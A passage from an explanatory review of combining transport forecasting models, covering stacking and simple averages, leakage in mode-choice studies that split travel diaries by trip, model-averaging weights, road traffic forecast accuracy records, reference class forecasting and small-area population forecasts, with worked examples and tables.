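Estimating weights leaves less data for the base models. Suppose 160 of New York's zones are in the training group. Wu and Levinson divided the training data in three different ways for stacking, so each time the base models would have about 107 zones and the meta-learner about 53. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating weights for five models from 53 outcomes adds at least 7.5% to the mean squared error. The base models also do worse with 107 zones than with 160. The simple average avoids both problems, because the base models can use all 160 zones and there are no weights to estimate.

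With thousands of pairs of zones, estimating the weights adds almost no error, though more than the rule suggests, because pairs that share a zone probably have related errors. Unequal weights are then worth using even if their advantage is small.

The amount of data may not be the whole explanation, because the relative quality of the component models also differed between the two tasks. Linear regression was the best single model for New York's zone totals, and gradient boosting was the best for its flows. Wu and Levinson isolate the effect of data better by predicting the same flows with different amounts of training data. The weighted average beat the best single model when there was little data but did worse when there was more.

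As the data increased, stacking's gain over the best single model first shrank and then grew, up to a point. Wu and Levinson's explanation is that the best single model improves faster than the meta-learners at first, but the meta-learners keep improving after it has most of the data it can use. A planner therefore can't assume that a moderate increase in data will make stacking more worthwhile.

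The flow test may also be easier than it looks. Trips from one zone to another usually resemble the trips in the opposite direction, and Wu and Levinson divided the data by zone of origin to try to stop models from using this similarity. But if zone A is in the training group and zone B is in the test group, the models train on trips from A to B and then predict trips from B to A. A flexible model could identify the pair from the two zones' characteristics and the distance between them, which might favour gradient boosting and the combinations that rely on it.

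### Choosing a method

The number of past outcomes matters less when one model is very bad. It can take hundreds of outcomes to tell whether the best weight on a model is 0.5 or 0.6, but only a handful to notice that its typical error is five times that of the others. A planner with little data can drop such a model and average the rest, as Wu and Levinson did with the decision tree. They apparently dropped it after seeing its test results, whereas a planner would have to decide from her training data.

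How bad a model has to be before it harms a simple average depends on how closely its errors follow the others'. Suppose four unbiased models each have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 62.5. Now add a fifth model with standard deviation *s* and the same correlation with the others. The variance of the new average is

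(1,000 + *s*² + 40*s*) / 25,

which is below 62.5 only if *s* is less than about 11. So a model that is a little over 10% worse than the rest already makes the average less accurate. If the fifth model's errors are unrelated to the others', the limit rises to about 24. A model that weak may be worth including if it uses different data, such as mobile phone records.

If a model is usually accurate but occasionally produces an absurd forecast, the planner has reason to keep the model and remove only the absurd forecasts, as in Arcadia. Using the median of the forecasts has a similar effect and doesn't require choosing a threshold.

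The ranking of the methods also depends on how the planner measures error. In the flow test, the neural network had small absolute errors on average but very large squared errors, because it was far off on some pairs of zones. For example, a model that misses by 10 trips on each of 100 pairs has a mean absolute error of 10 and a mean squared error of 100. A model that misses by 5 trips on 99 pairs and by 300 on the last has a lower mean absolute error, about 8, but a mean squared error of about 925.

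| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10.0 | 100 |
| Second model | 8.0 | 925 |
| Simple average | 9.0 | 296 |

The second model has the lowest absolute error, the first has the lowest squared error, and their average ranks second on both measures. Absolute error is the better guide for a company that is positioning cars and loses about the same amount for every trip it gets wrong, so it should use the second model. A planner deciding where to build pick-up bays should probably prefer the first, since an error of 300 trips could put a row of bays on a street that doesn't need them.

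## Tests on how people choose their mode of travel

A mode choice model estimates how likely each traveller is to take each available mode. The most common kind, the logit model, gives each mode a score, called its utility, which falls as the trip gets slower or more expensive. The probability of taking a mode is *e* raised to its utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the modes. If the car has a utility of −1 and the bus has −2, the quantities are 0.368 and 0.135, so the traveller has a 73% chance of taking the car and 27% of taking the bus. A planner forecasts the number of bus passengers by adding up the bus probabilities of all travellers.

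Researchers usually score these models by their log-likelihood. If this traveller takes the car, the model scores the logarithm of 0.73, which is −0.31. If she takes the bus, it scores −1.31. The log-likelihood is the sum of these scores, and a sum closer to zero is better. The sum depends on the number of choices, so the average per choice is easier to interpret. A model that gave every chosen mode a probability of 50% would average −0.69.

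Log-likelihood ignores how a model divides probability among the modes a person didn't choose. Suppose two models give a 60% probability of walking to someone who walks. One gives the bus 30% and the car 10%, and the other does the reverse. Their scores are the same, but across many such people the first model would forecast three times as many bus passengers. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models*, found such differences between real models with similar log-likelihoods. They suggest also reporting the average probability a model gives each mode, separately for people who chose the car, people who chose the bus, and so on.

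### How many trees

Logit models usually apply one equation to everyone, although people may well decide in different ways. In *Using ensembles of decision trees to predict transport mode choice decisions*, Rasouli and Timmermans (2014) tried to allow for this with a random forest, whose trees vote on the mode. One tree may depend mainly on trip distance and another on the traveller's age and income. But these differences come from chance, not from evidence about how people decide, and no traveller belongs to a particular tree. Rasouli and Timmermans accept that this makes the method more technical than behavioural.

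They used a 2004 Dutch survey in which 1,446 respondents from the Rotterdam area recorded one day's trips. They fitted the trees on half the data and tested them on the other half. The share of wrong predictions fell substantially as the number of trees rose from 5 to 20. After that it was more or less stable, though it rose again at 35 and at 100 trees. Käso's formula also gives little further gain beyond 20 forecasts, though it applies to averages, not votes.

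The test compared ensembles of different sizes only with each other, not with a logit model, so it doesn't show whether a planner should switch from logit to an ensemble. Some of the cases were also easy. The distance class "no movement" covered 19% of them, and one possible outcome was "no transportation", so the trees could probably get about a fifth of the answers right from that class alone.

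### Trips by the same person

Other researchers compared tree ensembles with logit models and reported large gains. Chang and colleagues found that a random forest predicted 80% of trips correctly and a logit model 53%. Hagenauer and Helbich reported 91% and 56%. Hillel (2020) repeated both studies in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice prediction* and found that most of the gain came from how the original researchers had split their data.

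Both studies used travel diaries, in which each person records many trips, and assigned individual trips to the training or test data at random. This can cause data leakage. Suppose a woman drives to work in the morning and home in the evening, and the morning trip is in the training data while the evening trip is in the test data. A flexible model can match the two trips by her age, her income and the length of the trip, and predict the car again without having learned anything that would help to predict a stranger's choice.

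Hillel counted how many test trips had a match in the training data. A match was a trip between the same two places, in either direction, by the same person or household and by the same mode. With a tenth of the trips held out, 96% of the test trips had a match in the six-week diaries that Chang and colleagues used. Even in a London survey that covered only one day per person, 68% had one.

He then reran the models, keeping each person's or household's trips together so that nobody appeared in both sets. The table shows the percentage of trips that his versions of the models predicted correctly.

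| Data and model | Trips split at random | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week diaries, logit | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| Six-week diaries, random forest | 87.9 | 66.3 |
| Dutch six-day diaries, logit | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Dutch six-day diaries, random forest | 91.4 | 58.3 |
| Dutch six-day diaries, gradient boosting | 81.4 | 61.4 |

Putting all of a person's trips in either the training data or the test data cut the random forest's lead from 21 percentage points to 2 in the six-week diaries, and from 34 to less than 1 in the Dutch ones. The logit model's accuracy hardly changed in the Dutch data, because a simple equation can't memorise individual people. Gradient boosting kept a lead of almost 4 points there, so some ensembles seem to have a modest advantage.

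Another fault in the six-week study was that its models could use the recorded duration and cost of each trip, which are almost enough to identify the mode. For example, a free trip is unlikely to be a bus ride, and a 10-kilometre trip that takes 12 minutes is not a walk. When Hillel also removed this information, the random forest's lead was just under 3 points, compared with 27 in the original study.

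Leakage can also lead a modeller to choose a worse model. Hillel tuned gradient boosting on two years of the London data, once with trips split at random and once with each household's trips kept in the same fold. With the random split, tuning selected much deeper trees, which are better at memorising, and the average log-likelihood in cross-validation was −0.467, against −0.634 with the household split. But on the following year's data, the model tuned with the random split scored −0.730 and the one tuned with the household split scored −0.651. A logit model scored −0.693, better than the first but worse than the second.

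Hillel lists Rasouli and Timmermans among 13 studies that split diaries by trip, but they describe the split as half of a set of 1,446 respondents, which could also mean that they split by person. Any leakage would have raised the accuracy of all their ensembles, so it casts more doubt on the reported accuracy than on the finding that about 20 trees are enough.

Predicting a single mode for each trip can also give the wrong total for each mode, even when the split is sound. If 100 travellers each have a 70% chance of driving and a 30% chance of taking the bus, a model that predicts the most likely mode for each forecasts 100 drivers and no bus passengers. In the Dutch data, Hillel found that one model predicted 5,494 public transport trips when people had made 9,300. A planner who needs to know how many buses to run should add up the probabilities rather than count votes.

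### Weights from each person's choices

In *Using a sequential latent class approach for model averaging*, Hancock, Hess and colleagues (2020) use model averaging to combine the probabilities from several models, each fitted separately to everyone in the data. For each person, they calculate the likelihood of her choices under each model. In a simple logit model, this is the product of the probabilities of her choices. If she made two choices with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the likelihood is 0.4.

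They then look for the weights that give the highest value of

Σₙ ln(Σₘ *w*ₘ*L*ₙₘ),

where *L*ₙₘ is the likelihood of person *n*'s choices under model *m*, and *w*ₘ is that model's weight. The weights can't be negative and sum to one. A repeated calculation called the expectation-maximisation algorithm finds them. Suppose there are two models, A and B, and three commuters.

| Commuter | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | A's share with equal weights |
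|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Carla | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

1. Give both models a weight of 0.5.
2. For each commuter, multiply each model's likelihood by its weight and work out A's share of the total. For Anna this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.
3. Average the shares over the commuters. The result, 0.54, is A's new weight, and B's is 0.46.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until the log-likelihood practically stops rising.

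The next round gives A a weight of 0.57, and the weights settle at about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The combination has a log-likelihood of −3.25, against −3.51 for A alone and −3.91 for B alone. Model B is worse overall, but it keeps about a third of the weight because it explains Carla's choices much better than A does. When there are many models, Hancock and colleagues drop any whose weight ends up below 1% and rerun the calculation with the rest.

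#### Commuters and their trains and buses

Hancock and colleagues tried this on a survey of 368 British public transport commuters. Each commuter chose ten times between their current trip and two hypothetical alternatives with different fares, travel times, crowding and delays, giving 3,680 choices in total. These choices were between versions of a public transport trip, not between modes.

Sixteen mixed logit models were fitted to the data. A mixed logit lets people differ in how much they mind a higher fare or a longer trip, but the modeller has to assume the shape of each sensitivity's distribution. The 16 models covered every combination of two possible shapes for four sensitivities. The best model had a log-likelihood of −2,963, and the weighted average of the models had one of −2,945. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the alternative a person chose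 from 44.7% to 44.9%.

The average can't do worse than the best single model on the data used to set the weights. Hancock and colleagues therefore repeated the whole procedure five times, each time with a different 80% of the data, and scored the results on the remaining 20%. In all five tests, the average beat the model that had fitted the 80% best, by between 3 and 20 points of log-likelihood. In one test, another of the 16 models matched the average, but a modeller would have had no reason to choose it in advance. Four different models fitted best across the five repetitions, even though any two of the fitting samples shared most of their data. The choice of a single model was therefore close to arbitrary, which is one argument for averaging here.

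Nine of the 16 models kept some weight in the full data, including the model with the worst overall fit. That model was also the best one for the largest number of commuters.

#### Getting to work in Sydney

The second test was on mode choice itself, using 5,173 journeys to work and back in Sydney, with seven modes from driving to cycling. The 16 models were simple logits that differed in whether cost, time in the vehicle, other time and distance entered directly or as logarithms. When cost enters as a logarithm, an extra dollar matters less on an expensive trip than on a cheap one.

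The best model scored −2,772 and the average scored −2,750. In five held-out tests, the average beat the best-fitting model every time, by 3 to 6 points. The largest gain raised the typical probability given to the mode people chose from about 59.1% to 59.4%. Unlike in the commuter survey, the same model fitted best every time, so the average did slightly better than a model whose selection was not arbitrary.

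The best model received two-thirds of the weight. The third-worst model received the next largest share, 20%. For each of the four variables, it used logarithms or direct values, whichever the best model did not. One model was the best of the 16 for the largest number of travellers but received no weight, probably because it resembled the top-weighted model and was worse overall. As with Bates and Granger's weights, a poor model can receive weight if it differs from the others.

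#### Latent classes and other mixtures

This method resembles a latent class model, which also gives weights to several sets of probabilities. In a latent class model, the modeller assumes, for instance, two groups of travellers, one in a hurry and one short of money, and estimates the groups' sensitivities and sizes together. Hancock and colleagues first fit every model to the whole sample, then estimate only the weights. Estimating everything together usually fits the data better, but it is harder and sometimes impossible. Different teams can also contribute models when the steps are separate, because calculating the weights requires only the likelihood of each person's choices under each model.

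It is risky to interpret the weights of either method as the shares of people who decide in different ways. In latent class models, large groups often appear to follow quite different decision rules. Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, checked this with model averaging, which correctly identified the rules in simulated data. In one of two real surveys, it found much less of the variety that latent class models usually report, while in the other it found clear differences in both rules and sensitivities. They conclude that latent class models may fit better mainly because people differ in how much they care about time, cost and so on, not in how they reach decisions.

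A better fit of this kind may not help with forecasting either. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, explain why. Suppose half the population drives on 90% of trips and the other half on 10%. A simple model that gives everyone a 50% chance of driving puts the probability that a person drives twice in a row at 0.25. A latent class model that has found the two groups puts it at

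0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

Because most people in this population make the same choice twice, the latent class model fits the data much better. But a planner predicting one trip by a stranger doesn't know which group the stranger belongs to, and both models give a 50% chance of driving.

The advantage returns for people whose earlier choices are known. After a person has driven once, there is a 90% chance that she belongs to the driving group, so the latent class model puts her probability of driving next time at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This is useful for a travel app with regular users, but rarely for a city forecast.

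Hess and van Cranenburgh compared models of mode choice using GPS data from 400 people, mostly in Yorkshire. A mixed logit fitted the estimation data better than a plain logit, with a log-likelihood of −2,605 against −3,789. But for people outside those data, the plain logit gave the highest average probability to the modes they took. In a second case study, on choices between COVID-19 vaccines, the mixtures also had no advantage in predicting new people's choices.

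Hancock and colleagues apparently scored each held-out British commuter's ten choices together, so their gains may not carry over to predicting a single choice by a new person. This is less of a concern for the Sydney models because they had no distributions of sensitivities.

### Averaging values of time and changes in demand

Planners also use choice models to estimate the value of travel time, which is how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. In a simple logit model, this is the effect of an extra hour on utility divided by the effect of an extra pound. Hancock and colleagues calculate this value for each model, then average the values using the model weights. Averaging the effects before dividing would give a different answer. Suppose an extra hour lowers utility by 6 and an extra pound lowers it by 0.5 in one model, while the figures are 3 and 1 in another. With equal weights,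 the values of time, £12 and £3, average £7.50, but dividing the averaged effects, 4.5 by 0.75, gives £6. The averaged effects have no clear meaning, because separately fitted logit models can measure utility on different scales.

Models that fit about equally well can imply very different values of time. For car travel by the lowest income group in Sydney, the values from the 16 models ranged from about A$1 to A$27 an hour, although the log-likelihoods of the models at the two extremes differed by less than 1%. Values from the five models that kept any weight in the average ranged from about A$4 to A$14. The best model gave A$11.40 and the average A$10.10. For the British commuters, compared with the best model, averaging lowered the value of time by 4% and raised the value of avoiding a crowded trip by 11%.

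Hancock and colleagues call the averaged values of time for Sydney reasonable and think that averaging protects against the errors of any one model. That is plausible, but the held-out tests can't confirm that the averaged value is more accurate, because they score predicted choices and nobody observes a value of time directly.

#### Percentage changes

Averaging a predicted change in demand needs more care. Suppose two models with equal weights predict how many people will take a train if parking becomes more expensive. The first predicts a 10% rise, from 100 to 110 passengers, and the second predicts a 1% rise, from 300 to 303. The average forecast rises from 200 to 206.5, or by 3.25%, but the average of the two percentages is 5.5%. For a train that has 200 passengers now, these percentages mean 6.5 and 11 extra passengers.

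The answers differ because the average forecast gives each model's percentage an influence in proportion to its starting level:

(100 × 10% + 300 × 1%) / 400 = 3.25%.

Hancock and colleagues recommend this calculation because it gives the change in the combined model's forecast. The average of the percentages doesn't correspond to any forecast of passenger numbers before and after.

In Sydney the two calculations give practically the same result. A 1% rise in the cost of driving increased train trips by 0.24% in the average model, and the weighted average of the separate models' percentages is also 0.24%. The best model gave 0.27%. The two calculations probably agree because a logit model with a separate constant for each mode reproduces the observed number of trips by each mode in the fitting data, so all the models start from the same level. The choice of calculation matters more when a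 planner combines models from different sources or applies them to another city, because their starting levels may then differ widely.

In Sydney, the models that kept some weight in the average gave increases in train trips of between 0.13% and 0.29%. Those that used the logarithm of cost gave the low figures, and those that used cost directly gave the high ones. Hancock and colleagues cite earlier work that found responses from the first kind of model often too low and those from the second often too high, which is a reason to prefer a figure in between. An averaged response is moderate, but it is harder to establish whether it is accurate enough for appraising a policy.

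### Weights that depend on the trip

In all these tests, Hancock and colleagues gave each model a weight that was the same for every person. A fixed weight is a compromise when models are good in different situations. Yan and Krueger (2026), in *Bridging Models and Modalities*, found this for ride-hailing drivers choosing between electric and conventional vehicles. Their data were 304 choices by 152 drivers interviewed on the street and 200 choices by 40 drivers in a laboratory, where an eye tracker recorded which information the drivers looked at. They fitted one model to each data set and combined the two models by stacking.

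The street model received all the weight when the aim was to predict only street choices, so the combined forecast was the same as the street model's. When the aim was to predict both street and laboratory choices, the weights were 0.69 for the street model and 0.31 for the laboratory model. The table shows the average log-likelihood per choice for drivers held out of the fitting.

| Model | Street choices | Laboratory choices | All choices |
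|---|---|---|---|
| Street model | −0.467 | −0.863 | −0.625 |
| Laboratory model | −0.736 | −0.742 | −0.739 |
| Combination | −0.515 | −0.760 | −0.613 |

The combination had the best overall score, mainly because it avoided the street model's worst mistakes about laboratory choices. But each model was better in its own setting. Someone who knew where each choice took place could have used the matching model and scored about −0.577. Yan and Krueger came close, with −0.582, by letting the weights vary with the driver's experience, attitudes and driving habits.

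#### Short and long trips

In *Combine and conquer*, Hess and van Cranenburgh let the weights depend on trip length. They wanted to know which models to trust for trips shorter or longer than those in the fitting data, a problem that arises when a survey contains few long journeys. They divided the trips by length into ten bands with equal numbers of trips, fitted the models on the middle six, and estimated the weights on the middle eight. The two extra bands let them learn how each model performs beyond the range it was fitted on.

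| Distance band | Yorkshire | London | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1.33 km | under 0.75 km | Testing only |
| 2 | 1.33–1.95 km | 0.75–1.11 km | Weights and testing |
| 3–8 | 1.95–11.95 km | 1.11–7.41 km | Models, weights and testing |
| 9 | 11.95–19.52 km | 7.41–11.22 km | Weights and testing |
| 10 | 19.52–105.9 km | 11.22–40.1 km | Testing only |

The Yorkshire data contain 10,990 trips by 415 people, who were tracked by GPS for two weeks. The London data contain 80,943 trips by 31,921 people. About a fifth of the trips were set aside for testing, and no traveller's trips appeared in both the fitting and test data, which meets Hillel's objection.

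Hess and van Cranenburgh combined four models. The first was a logit. In Yorkshire they used a nested logit, which allows similar modes, such as the bus and train, to compete more closely with each other. The second, decision field theory, comes from psychology and assumes a person's preferences change while she thinks about the options. The other two were a neural network and XGBoost, neither of which starts from a theory of how people choose. A separate small neural network calculated the weight given to each model, using only the trip's distance and the logarithm and square of that distance.

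*Combine and conquer* describes the usual view that models with a behavioural theory are better at predicting choices in new conditions, and notes that this view doesn't necessarily rest on evidence. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021) gives the argument for it, which is that forecasting for new conditions requires knowledge of what causes people's choices. Theory supplies some of this knowledge, although a poor theory still gives poor forecasts. Machine learning, by contrast, does best when conditions match those in the training data.

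For example, a 60-kilometre trip would take about 12 hours on foot. A logit model lowers the utility of walking with every extra minute, so it would give walking almost no chance. A set of decision trees fitted on trips of up to 12 kilometres would treat 12 hours the same as the longest walking times in its data, so it might give walking too high a probability.

#### What the weights and scores showed

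Within the range of distances used to fit the models, the neural network and XGBoost received almost all the weight. Outside that range, the weight shifted towards the logit and decision field theory, but the pattern differed between London and Yorkshire. For short trips, the logit received more than 80% of the weight in London, while the two behavioural models together received only a small share in Yorkshire. For long trips, the nested logit received most of the weight in Yorkshire, while the neural network kept a large share in London that fell as distance increased.

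The table shows the log-likelihoods on the test data, for trips of all lengths.

| Model | Yorkshire | London |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −826 | −11,765 |
| Decision field theory | −806 | −11,427 |
| Neural network | −805 | −11,449 |
| XGBoost | −807 | −12,038 |
| Weighted average | −767 | −11,115 |

The average did best in both places. Compared with the best single model, it raised the typical probability given to the mode people chose from 68.3% to 69.6% in Yorkshire and from 49.6% to 50.5% in London. A planner who picked the single model with the best score on the data used for the weights would have chosen the neural network in Yorkshire, which was also the best single model on the test. In London the planner would have chosen XGBoost, which did worst on the test, so the gain from averaging was larger there.

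The average was the best model, or tied for best, in only 4 of the 10 distance bands in Yorkshire and 5 in London. It leads overall because it never depends on a model that does badly in some bands. For the shortest trips, the logit beat it in both places. For the longest trips, the average was clearly the best. Contrary to the usual view, the neural network and XGBoost did comparatively well on these trips, and in London the logit did much worse than on shorter ones.

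Hess and van Cranenburgh conclude that averaging helps most outside the range of the fitting data. Their London scores support this better than their Yorkshire ones. For the shortest and longest trips together, the average scored −0.577 per trip in London, against −0.603 for the best single model, a total gain of about 82 over 3,211 trips. In Yorkshire the average scored −0.248, against −0.252 for the best single model, XGBoost. That is a total gain of only about 1.5 over 377 trips, whereas the average beat XGBoost by 40 over all distances. Nearly all of the improvement in Yorkshire therefore seems to have come from distances within the range of the fitting data.

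They also fitted the models and estimated the weights on the same trips from the middle bands, which can give too much weight to flexible models that fit those trips too closely. To check this, they repeated the London test, estimating the weights on separate data. The average scored −11,205, slightly worse than before but still better than any single model, and the weights followed much the same pattern.

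The comparison does not show how much the changing weights contributed. Hess and van Cranenburgh compare their average with its four component models but not with an equally weighted average, which would not have required estimating weights. In Yorkshire, where three of the four models scored almost the same, an equally weighted average might have achieved a good part of the gain.

Defining new conditions by trip length may also favour some models. Hess and van Cranenburgh point out that models with few parameters often extend more smoothly beyond their data, so the results could differ for other variables. In the published version, they take a first step beyond trip length by also trying the Gower distance, which combines differences in several characteristics of a trip into one number. A trip of ordinary length at an unusually high price could then count as unfamiliar.

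The tests did not cover later years, other places or new modes. A planner forecasting the use of a city's first tram can use this method to see how the models perform on longer or shorter trips by car, bus and bicycle, but has no tram trips from which to estimate the weights.

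## Long-range forecasts checked against what happened

A traffic forecast for a new road can be checked against only one outcome, years later, so measuring how far such forecasts miss requires a large archive of old ones. The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also known as NCHRP Report 934, is the largest comparison of forecast and actual traffic, covering 1,291 road projects in six US states and four European countries.

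In the first year with a count after opening, traffic was on average 5.6% below the forecast, and the average difference in either direction was 17%. In 90% of the projects, the count was between 38% below the forecast and 37% above it. For a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, that range is about 12,400 to 27,400. Even so, few errors were large enough to change the number of lanes a road needed. About 1% of road segments would have needed another lane to keep traffic flowing as planned, and about 4% could have been built with fewer.

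Most of these forecasts looked no more than five years ahead, so they were not really long-range. For the 131 that looked further, traffic counts differed from the forecast by 30% on average, and 90% of counts fell between 45% below and 72% above it. Planners often also forecast traffic for twenty years after opening, but the comparison uses the opening year. The projects are not a random sample, because agencies supplied whatever records they had kept. Recent records include many routine jobs such as resurfacing, where the forecaster already knows how busy the road is.

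### Errors that every model would share

The economy strongly affected the results. The National Academies estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year is associated with about 3% less traffic. A road that opens when unemployment is 9.5% would therefore carry about 15% less traffic than one with the same forecast that opens when it is 4.5%. Many of the projects opened during or soon after the recession of 2008–09. Adjusting for the extra unemployment of those years changes the average count for the whole sample from 5.6% below forecast to 1.3% above.

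Averaging several models would not have removed this error, because a planner in 2005 would have given them all much the same assumptions about jobs and incomes. The recession explains the average error but not the spread, which remains after the adjustment. The spread could come from errors specific to one model or from local errors that would have affected any model, such as a wrong population forecast for the district.

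The National Academies reworked five forecasts with corrected inputs to find out what had gone wrong on particular roads. The table shows how far each traffic count was from its forecast before and after the corrections.

| Project | Original difference | Inputs corrected | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road extension, Ohio | −43% | Jobs, population, car ownership, fuel price, travel speeds | −28% |
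| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | Jobs, population, fuel price | −56% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston (new links) | −16% | Jobs, population, fuel price | −10% |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | Jobs, population, traffic from outside the area | −8% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | Population, fuel price | −6% |

The National Academies conclude that the corrections removed most of the error in four of the five cases. The figures in the table support this only for Cynthiana, where traffic entering from outside the area was 43% lower than the forecasters had assumed.

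At Eastown, correcting jobs, population, car ownership and fuel prices reduced the gap from 43% to 34%. Any other model with the same inputs would probably have had a similar error from them. Correcting the travel speeds reduced the gap by another 6 points. A second model might have predicted different speeds, so averaging the two forecasts could have reduced that part of the error. The cause of most of the error at the Indian Street Bridge is unknown, so a second model might have avoided it or made the same mistake.

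Planners can reduce some shared errors by varying the inputs as well as the models. If three travel models use three separate population forecasts, their average depends less on any one population forecast. The average will still be too high if there is a recession that none of the forecasters expected.

### A combination in the road record

For 177 of the projects, forecasters used their judgement to combine a travel model's output with the trend in past traffic counts. The table compares these forecasts with those based on only a regional travel model or only a count trend.

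| Method | Projects | Average difference | Average size of difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count trend | 252 | −0.1% | 22.2% | 31.2 |
| Travel model | 179 | −8.4% | 16.9% | 21.8 |
| Judgement combining both | 177 | −11.8% | 17.8% | 19.9 |

The combined forecasts had the least scatter but the most bias. Their root mean squared error, which counts both, was 23.1%, about the same as the travel models' 23.3% and lower than the trends' 31.2%.

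But these are different roads, so the table can't show whether adding the trend helped. Combining a model that is 8% too high with a trend that is right on average would normally give a bias between zero and 8%. The larger bias here suggests forecasters used judgement on a different mix of projects, or that their judgement pushed the forecasts up. The method is also unknown for 676 of the 1,291 projects.

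### Using the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting combines a model's forecast for one project with the record of how forecasts for similar projects turned out. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, collects the errors in their forecasts, and uses those errors to adjust the new forecast and put a range around it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, developed the method for infrastructure from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had found that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects went.

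The National Academies' road record can serve as the reference class. Their method is quantile regression, which fits a line so that a chosen share of the outcomes falls below it. The line with half of the counts below it is

count = 37 + 0.94 × forecast.

The line −827 + 0.62 × forecast has 5% of counts below it, and the line 2,940 + 1.42 × forecast has 95% below it.

In the bypass example at the start, three models forecast 17,000, 21,000 and 28,000 vehicles a day, averaging 22,000. Putting 22,000 into the three formulas gives a central forecast of about 20,700 and a 90% range from about 12,800 to 34,200. This range is almost twice as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest of the three forecasts. It may be somewhat too wide, because the formulas come from single forecasts and an average of three should have smaller errors. But when models share inputs, their forecasts can easily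 be closer together than their accuracy justifies.

Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, recommend ranges of this kind because the usual ones depend on the modeller's assumptions about how far the inputs might vary. These ranges also have a practical advantage because, as the National Academies' *Using Measured Accuracy to Communicate Uncertainty* points out, a planner may not have time to rerun a slow model many times with different inputs, and a simple trend line has few inputs to vary.

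#### Objections

The correction depends on the reference class, which the forecaster has to choose. Suppose a planner wants to correct a forecast of 10,000 vehicles a day for a toll road. Studies reviewed by the National Academies found traffic about 45% below forecast in the first year on Australian toll roads, 23% below on a sample of 100 toll roads, and about 4% above on 68 Norwegian ones. The corrected forecast could therefore be 5,500, 7,700 or 10,400. A narrower class contains projects more like the planned road, but fewer of them, so its average error is less certain.

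Past errors may also be a poor guide to future ones. On roads that opened between 1991 and 2000, traffic was on average 16% above forecast. A planner who used that record to correct a later forecast of 10,000 vehicles would have raised it to about 11,600. But on roads that opened between 2003 and 2008, traffic was on average 8% below forecast, which in this case would be about 9,200 vehicles. The correction would have tripled the error, from 800 to 2,400.

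Another objection is that the record includes only projects that were built. Suppose two proposed bypasses would each carry 10,000 vehicles, and the forecasts are 9,000 and 11,000. The forecasts are right on average, but the city builds the bypass with the higher forecast. The record then contains a single road with traffic 9% below forecast. A planner who used that record to cut the forecasts for every new proposal would be correcting for a bias that the city's choice created.

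Forecasters can also adapt to the correction. If a consultant who wants a road built knows that the ministry will cut her forecast by 6%, she can raise it by 6% first.

These objections apply more to shifting the forecast than to widening its range. The average error has changed sign over the decades, but the errors have stayed large. On roads that opened after 2012, 90% of counts still lay between 43% below the forecast and 13% above it. The correction helps only on average. In the original example, the bypass carried 24,000 vehicles, so shifting the forecast from 22,000 to 20,700 would have made it worse.

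### Averaging population forecasts

Most urban models need a forecast of how many people will live in each small area. Statistical offices publish populations for thousands of areas every year, so researchers can test combined forecasts on far more cases than they have for roads.

In *Can machine learning improve small area population forecasts?*, Grossman, Bandara and colleagues forecast the populations of 2,066 areas in Australia and 2,053 in New Zealand up to five years ahead. They used data up to 2011 for Australia and 2015 for New Zealand, then compared the forecasts with the published populations for the following years. The median population of the areas at the start was about 9,000 in Australia and about 2,000 in New Zealand.

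The combined forecast uses six models. Four are standard in demography. One of these keeps each area's share of the national population constant, and the other three extend the area's own past growth in different ways. The fifth model is a form of exponential smoothing, and the sixth is a gradient boosting model trained on all the areas in a country at once. The table shows the median percentage error across areas after five years.

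| Forecast | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 3.30% | 3.09% |
| Average error of the six single models | 3.98% | 4.26% |
| Simple average of all six | 3.13% | 3.87% |
| Average without the highest and lowest forecasts | 3.09% | 4.00% |
| Weights set by a machine learning algorithm | 3.59% | 3.82% |
| Average of the three models that did best in earlier years | 3.28% | 3.27% |

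The simple average had a 5% lower error than the best single model in Australia, but a 25% higher error in New Zealand. Gradient boosting was the best model in New Zealand but only the fourth best in Australia, so its success in one country would have been a poor reason to choose it in the other. The average of three models selected on past accuracy did well in both. With about two thousand areas, planners have enough data to identify the clearly worse models, though they usually don't have enough to do this for roads.

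Adding a different kind of model also helped. When Grossman and colleagues added gradient boosting to the simple average of the four demographic models, the median error fell by 6% in both countries, even though gradient boosting alone was less accurate in Australia than three of those four models.

#### Ten years ahead

In *Evaluation of the best M4 competition methods for small area population forecasting*, Wilson, Grossman and Temple tested the ten leading methods from that competition, most of them combinations, on nearly the same areas, five and ten years ahead. They compared these methods with two simple benchmarks. The first extends each area's past growth. The second averages two models, one that keeps each area's share of the national population constant and one that gives it a share of national growth based on its past growth.

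In New Zealand, the simple two-model average had a lower median error after ten years (6.5%) than any of the ten competition methods. In Australia its error was 7.1%, compared with 6.0% to 7.7% for the competition methods, depending partly on whether Wilson and colleagues scaled the forecasts to match a national total. All the methods produced some poor forecasts, with errors above 20% in about 10% to 16% of areas after ten years.

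A method from a forecasting competition, which takes the simple average of three models' forecasts, predicted more than 43 million people for one New Zealand area, about eight times the country's population. At least one of the three models must have forecast even more. Wilson and colleagues replaced the figure before calculating the results, as a planner would. Taking the median of the three forecasts would have avoided the problem if only one model had failed.

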